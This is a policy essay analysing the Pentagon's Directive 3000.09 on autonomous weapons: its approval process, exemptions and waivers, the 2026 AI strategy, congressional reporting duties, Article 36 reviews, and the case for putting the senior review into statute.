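The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any kind of weapon, but it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous ones. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval.

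Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a valley and then dives onto a tank. If an operator picks out a column of tanks and the drone can attack only that column, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator can tell it to attack any tank of a certain model that enters the valley, it is autonomous and needs approval, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group. A drone that offers both modes also needs approval.

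Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt:

- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
- weapons that act on equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming it.

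The exemptions for defence are reasonable because nobody can aim by hand at dozens of missiles arriving within a minute. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons leaves a larger gap. A weapon that finds possible targets and shows them to an operator counts as semi-autonomous if the operator makes the final choice, even with only ten seconds for each target. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The department could narrow the gap by testing operators with planted errors and treating a weapon as autonomous if it works too fast for them to notice the errors.

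### Two approvals and a waiver

A weapon that needs senior approval must get it twice. For a major programme, the first approval comes before Milestone B, when full engineering development starts. The second comes before fielding, meaning operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
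| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have confirmed this, including for training and controls |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures |
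| Ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | The use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. The directive's flow chart gives the result of a refusal as "Do not develop or field the system." The approvers also work outside the programme building the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review, so a contractor can't get a modest version approved and then release a different one as an update.

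A weapon bought through one of the department's faster routes still needs the review, because the second approval applies to any weapon entering operational use, including a prototype.

The criteria are vaguer than the procedure. The directive sets no figure for reliability, and "appropriate" human judgement has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" "a flexible term", because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That is true, but it means two conscientious officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

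A service such as the Army also makes the first decision about whether its weapon needs the review. The directive requires purchasing rules to make the service record why a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise on borderline cases, but only if the service asks. New York employers could similarly decide whether the city's hiring law covered their software. The working group could discourage careless claims by checking a random sample of the exemptions each year, which would take little time.

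The deputy secretary can waive both approvals for "urgent military need" if any of the four officials who carry out the reviews asks. The directive doesn't define urgency, require written reasons or set an end date for the waiver. As worded, though, the waiver lifts only the senior review, so the service still has to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

### What a record of no reviews means

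As of 2023, more than ten years after the first version of the directive, no weapon had reportedly needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department in June 2026 as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

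The simplest explanation is that few weapons needed approval. Homing missiles and supervised defences against incoming missiles fit the exemptions well. Early research does not need approval either. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, stressed to reporters in 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work.

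The review may also have worked as a deterrent. A programme manager who expects to spend months persuading three very senior officials may decide to keep an operator in charge of choosing targets, so the rule could have changed designs without a single review taking place. Whether this was a good result depends on the weapon, since jamming can cut an operator's link to a drone and leave it useless.

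Services may also have classed autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid the review, or the department may have held reviews in secret. The public evidence can't show which explanation is right, but the exemption records could. If they cover mostly missiles and ship defences, few weapons needed the review. If they include many drones that can choose their own targets but whose makers say they intend them to wait for an operator, the services have been avoiding the review.

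A shortage of candidates seems the most likely explanation for the years before 2023, but it has become less convincing since. In late 2023 the Pentagon was trying to field thousands of cheap drones under its Replicator programme. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the programme to speed up decisions on autonomous weapons.

### The January 2026 strategy

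The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January does not mention Directive 3000.09. The strategy is best known for its order on "any lawful use" wording in contracts, but other parts could do more to weaken the department's internal rules.

Secretary Pete Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". He wanted to eliminate what he called "blockers", including testing and certification, contracting, and other policies that slow experiments and fielding. The strategy does not require the board to give reasons for a waiver, limit how long it lasts or report it outside the department.

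Almost every American rule discussed so far lacks a basis in statute, including the ethical principles and the senior review of autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the board could waive that review, because the directive reserves that power for the deputy secretary, but the strategy is a later order from the deputy secretary's superior. The under secretary who was told to create the board is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so the same person must both examine such weapons and remove obstacles to them.

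The strategy also measures officials by their speed:

- The AI office must track how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" reach users and report to the deputy secretary every month. One project develops AI agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution".
- The office must rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.
- Suppliers must be able to get their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
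- Measures of how much people use a system, and of its effect on missions, will largely decide its future funding.

None of these measures explicitly counts errors or harm to civilians, though the AI office could include them under "mission impact". A manager whose project is falling in the monthly ranking has a reason to ask for a waiver. The deputy secretary, who reads the ranking, also decides on waivers of the senior review.

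Hegseth justified the emphasis on speed by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and may have meant either how reliably AI does what people intend or how well the department's offices agree with one another. The second reading is much less alarming, but an official who wants to skip a safety test could rely on the first.

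On either reading, the judgement can't be right for every system. Suppose a new defence against drones would save four soldiers' lives a month, and a three-month review would catch any serious fault. Skipping the review would save 12 lives. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 200 people, the review would save 20 lives on average, so the department should wait. At 5%, it would save only 10, and the department should skip it. Officials need an estimate of the risk from the particular weapon, and a review is one of the main ways to get one.

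The strategy did not mention or rescind the 2020 ethical principles. Directive 3000.09 reprints all five and requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with them. The Congressional Research Service still described that requirement as current on 26 March, eleven weeks after the strategy appeared.

The principles are still in a weak position. Hegseth headed his passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. The office could therefore rewrite the guidance that gives the principles practical meaning without changing the principles themselves. An engineer can still cite them as being in force but can't expect much support from superiors. But a future secretary who wanted to revive them would not need to adopt them again.

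### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews of the directive after that. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

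Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He called the timetable "compressed" and asked how the department had studied the risks of any change. According to DefenseScoop, he argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to American forces. He added that this gave adversaries a reason to trigger such accidents. Because his argument ties safety to military strength, it may persuade officials who dismiss ethical arguments.

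In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating but not replacing. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons determines which ones go to senior officials for review, so a small change to it could matter more than a new set of principles.

The department may have missed the September deadline, or it may have finished a new version without publishing it. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 text remains in force. When one does appear, a reader should check these points before its statements of principle:

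- Do three officials outside the programme still have to approve a weapon, and do they do so twice?
- Has the list of exempt weapons grown?
- Who can grant a waiver, and when does it end?
- Do the reviewers still have to consider the ethical principles?

The memorandum has a better waiver provision than the directive. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy. Agencies can waive that requirement, but a waiver can last no more than a year, and the agency must report it to two of the president's advisers. The Pentagon could put the same limits on waivers for autonomous weapons.

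### What Congress has added

Congress has used three annual defence authorisation acts to find out what the department does with the directive:

- **Fiscal 2024:** the department must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and explain why.
- **Fiscal 2025:** it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
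- **Fiscal 2026:** it must tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice has to give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

The third duty, whose text appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also applies to any directive that replaces the current one, so the department can't avoid it by renumbering the directive. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

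Because of the reporting requirement, the department now has to put its reasons for a waiver in writing for people who control its budget, and an official who can't think of a respectable reason may decide against the waiver. But the committees can't cancel a waiver, and they may learn of it late. If the deputy secretary waives the review on 1 March, they may not hear until 31 March, when soldiers may already be using the weapon.

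The duty to notify covers a waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, which may leave a gap. If the Barrier Removal Board waived the senior review using its own authority, the department's lawyers could argue that the waiver was not "under" the directive and that the committees did not need to be told. Congress could fix this by requiring notice of any decision to skip a requirement in the directive, whatever authority the decision relied on.

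The bill for fiscal 2027 could go much further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would put the senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The department would have to keep records of how weapons chose their targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced most of this language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

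The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more decisions to the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human oversight. A separate bipartisan House bill would legally require human judgement over the use of force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

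The 2027 act appears not to have become law by early December 2026. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such limits. The watchdog group POGO has described the act as "almost done".

Even if the Senate's language becomes law, the weapons may not be tested thoroughly. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected, and the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

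### The treaty duty to review new weapons

Many countries are also bound by treaty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so American legal reviews rest on the Defense Department's own directives.

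| | The American senior review | American reporting duties | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the weapon reliable, lawful and under appropriate human judgement? | What did the department waive, change or approve? | Would using the weapon be illegal? |
| Who judges | Senior officials outside the programme | Congressional committees | The state itself |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None in the waiver-notice law | None |
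| Who can end it | The department | Congress | A government that leaves the treaty |

Article 36 is the hardest of these rules to drop. A state that leaves the Protocol remains bound for a year after giving notice. If it is then fighting a war covered by the Protocol, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters evidently expected governments to want to leave in wartime.

The duty also applies while a state is still studying a weapon, whereas the American senior review starts only before formal development. However, the Protocol sets out no procedure for the review, creates no body to inspect it and does not oblige a state to publish the result, so a government could carry out a cursory review and claim that it had complied.

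Article 36 also covers less than most AI ethics frameworks. It applies only to weapons and methods of warfare, and it requires states to check only whether using them would be lawful. A weapon can be lawful to use in some circumstances and still fail too often for a sensible commander to rely on it.

Software updates are also a problem, because the treaty refers to a "new" weapon and each state decides whether changed software makes an old drone new. The American directive handles this better by listing the kinds of change that require a fresh review. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists oversight throughout a weapon's life among its remedies for the weaknesses in existing law and ethical rules. A country could use the American list to decide when its treaty review must start again.

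### Should the rule be easy to change?

One argument for making the rules easy to revise is that the technology changes quickly. When the Pentagon wrote the first directive in 2012, nobody was planning to put a general-purpose chatbot into a command post. A law that fixed the best test methods of that year would now require outdated tests. Soldiers' needs also change during a war. An enemy who jams radio links can make a remotely piloted drone useless overnight, and a commander can't wait for the next session of Congress to get one that operates on its own. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that better targeting could reduce civilian deaths, in which case delay would harm people on both sides.

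These are good reasons to keep technical details out of statute. But the department made little use of its freedom to revise, even in a decade when machine learning transformed the field. It amended the 2012 directive in 2017 and replaced it in 2023, when Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor". He said the timing came from a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

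The case for entrenching a safety rule is that leaders will want to drop it when it is most likely to stop something. Having promised a fleet of drones by October, for example, makes a leader much more annoyed by the review. The directive lasted through several changes of president without a statute to protect it, so a policy can endure while successive leaders broadly accept it, but it needs that protection once a leader rejects it. Executives at AI companies have also changed safety commitments on their own, as Google's did when they removed its weapons pledge and Anthropic's did when they replaced its general promise to pause.

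A statute can age badly, which its supporters sometimes underestimate. If Congress copies the directive's definitions into law, it may also make permanent the exemption for software that gives an operator ten seconds to approve a target. But supporters of flexibility exaggerate when they treat a statute as too slow to change. Congress can amend it through the defence authorisation act it passes every year, which is as often as the president's memorandum calls for the directive to be reviewed.

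Congress should write the rules for approvals, waivers and reports into law and leave the test methods to the department. A statute might read: "No autonomous weapon may enter operational use until the three officials named in this section have approved it in writing. The deputy secretary may waive this requirement for one weapon in one conflict for up to 90 days, and must send the defence committees the reasons within 72 hours. Only Congress may extend a waiver. The department may revise its test standards at any time if it publishes the changes."

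Under that law, a commander facing sudden jamming could have a new drone within days. The department would then have three months to complete the review while the drone was in use. If it had not convinced its own officials by then, it would have to explain to Congress why soldiers should keep using the drone. A secretary who wanted quick approval could still appoint three compliant officials, but their names would be on the approvals.

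Congress has an unusual opportunity to ask for something like this. The Pentagon wants to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a full command needs authority from Congress, and that officials planned to discuss its purchasing powers with legislators by 31 December. Congress could grant those powers on condition that the command's weapons pass the senior review, much as it once made research funding depend on approval by a review board.

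The condition would fill a gap in the directive. Its list of officials who must submit weapons for approval includes the secretaries of the military departments and the head of special operations, but not the commander of a new organisation. But Congress has less bargaining power than it had over universities that needed grants. The project's leaders wrote in their memo of 30 November that, without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
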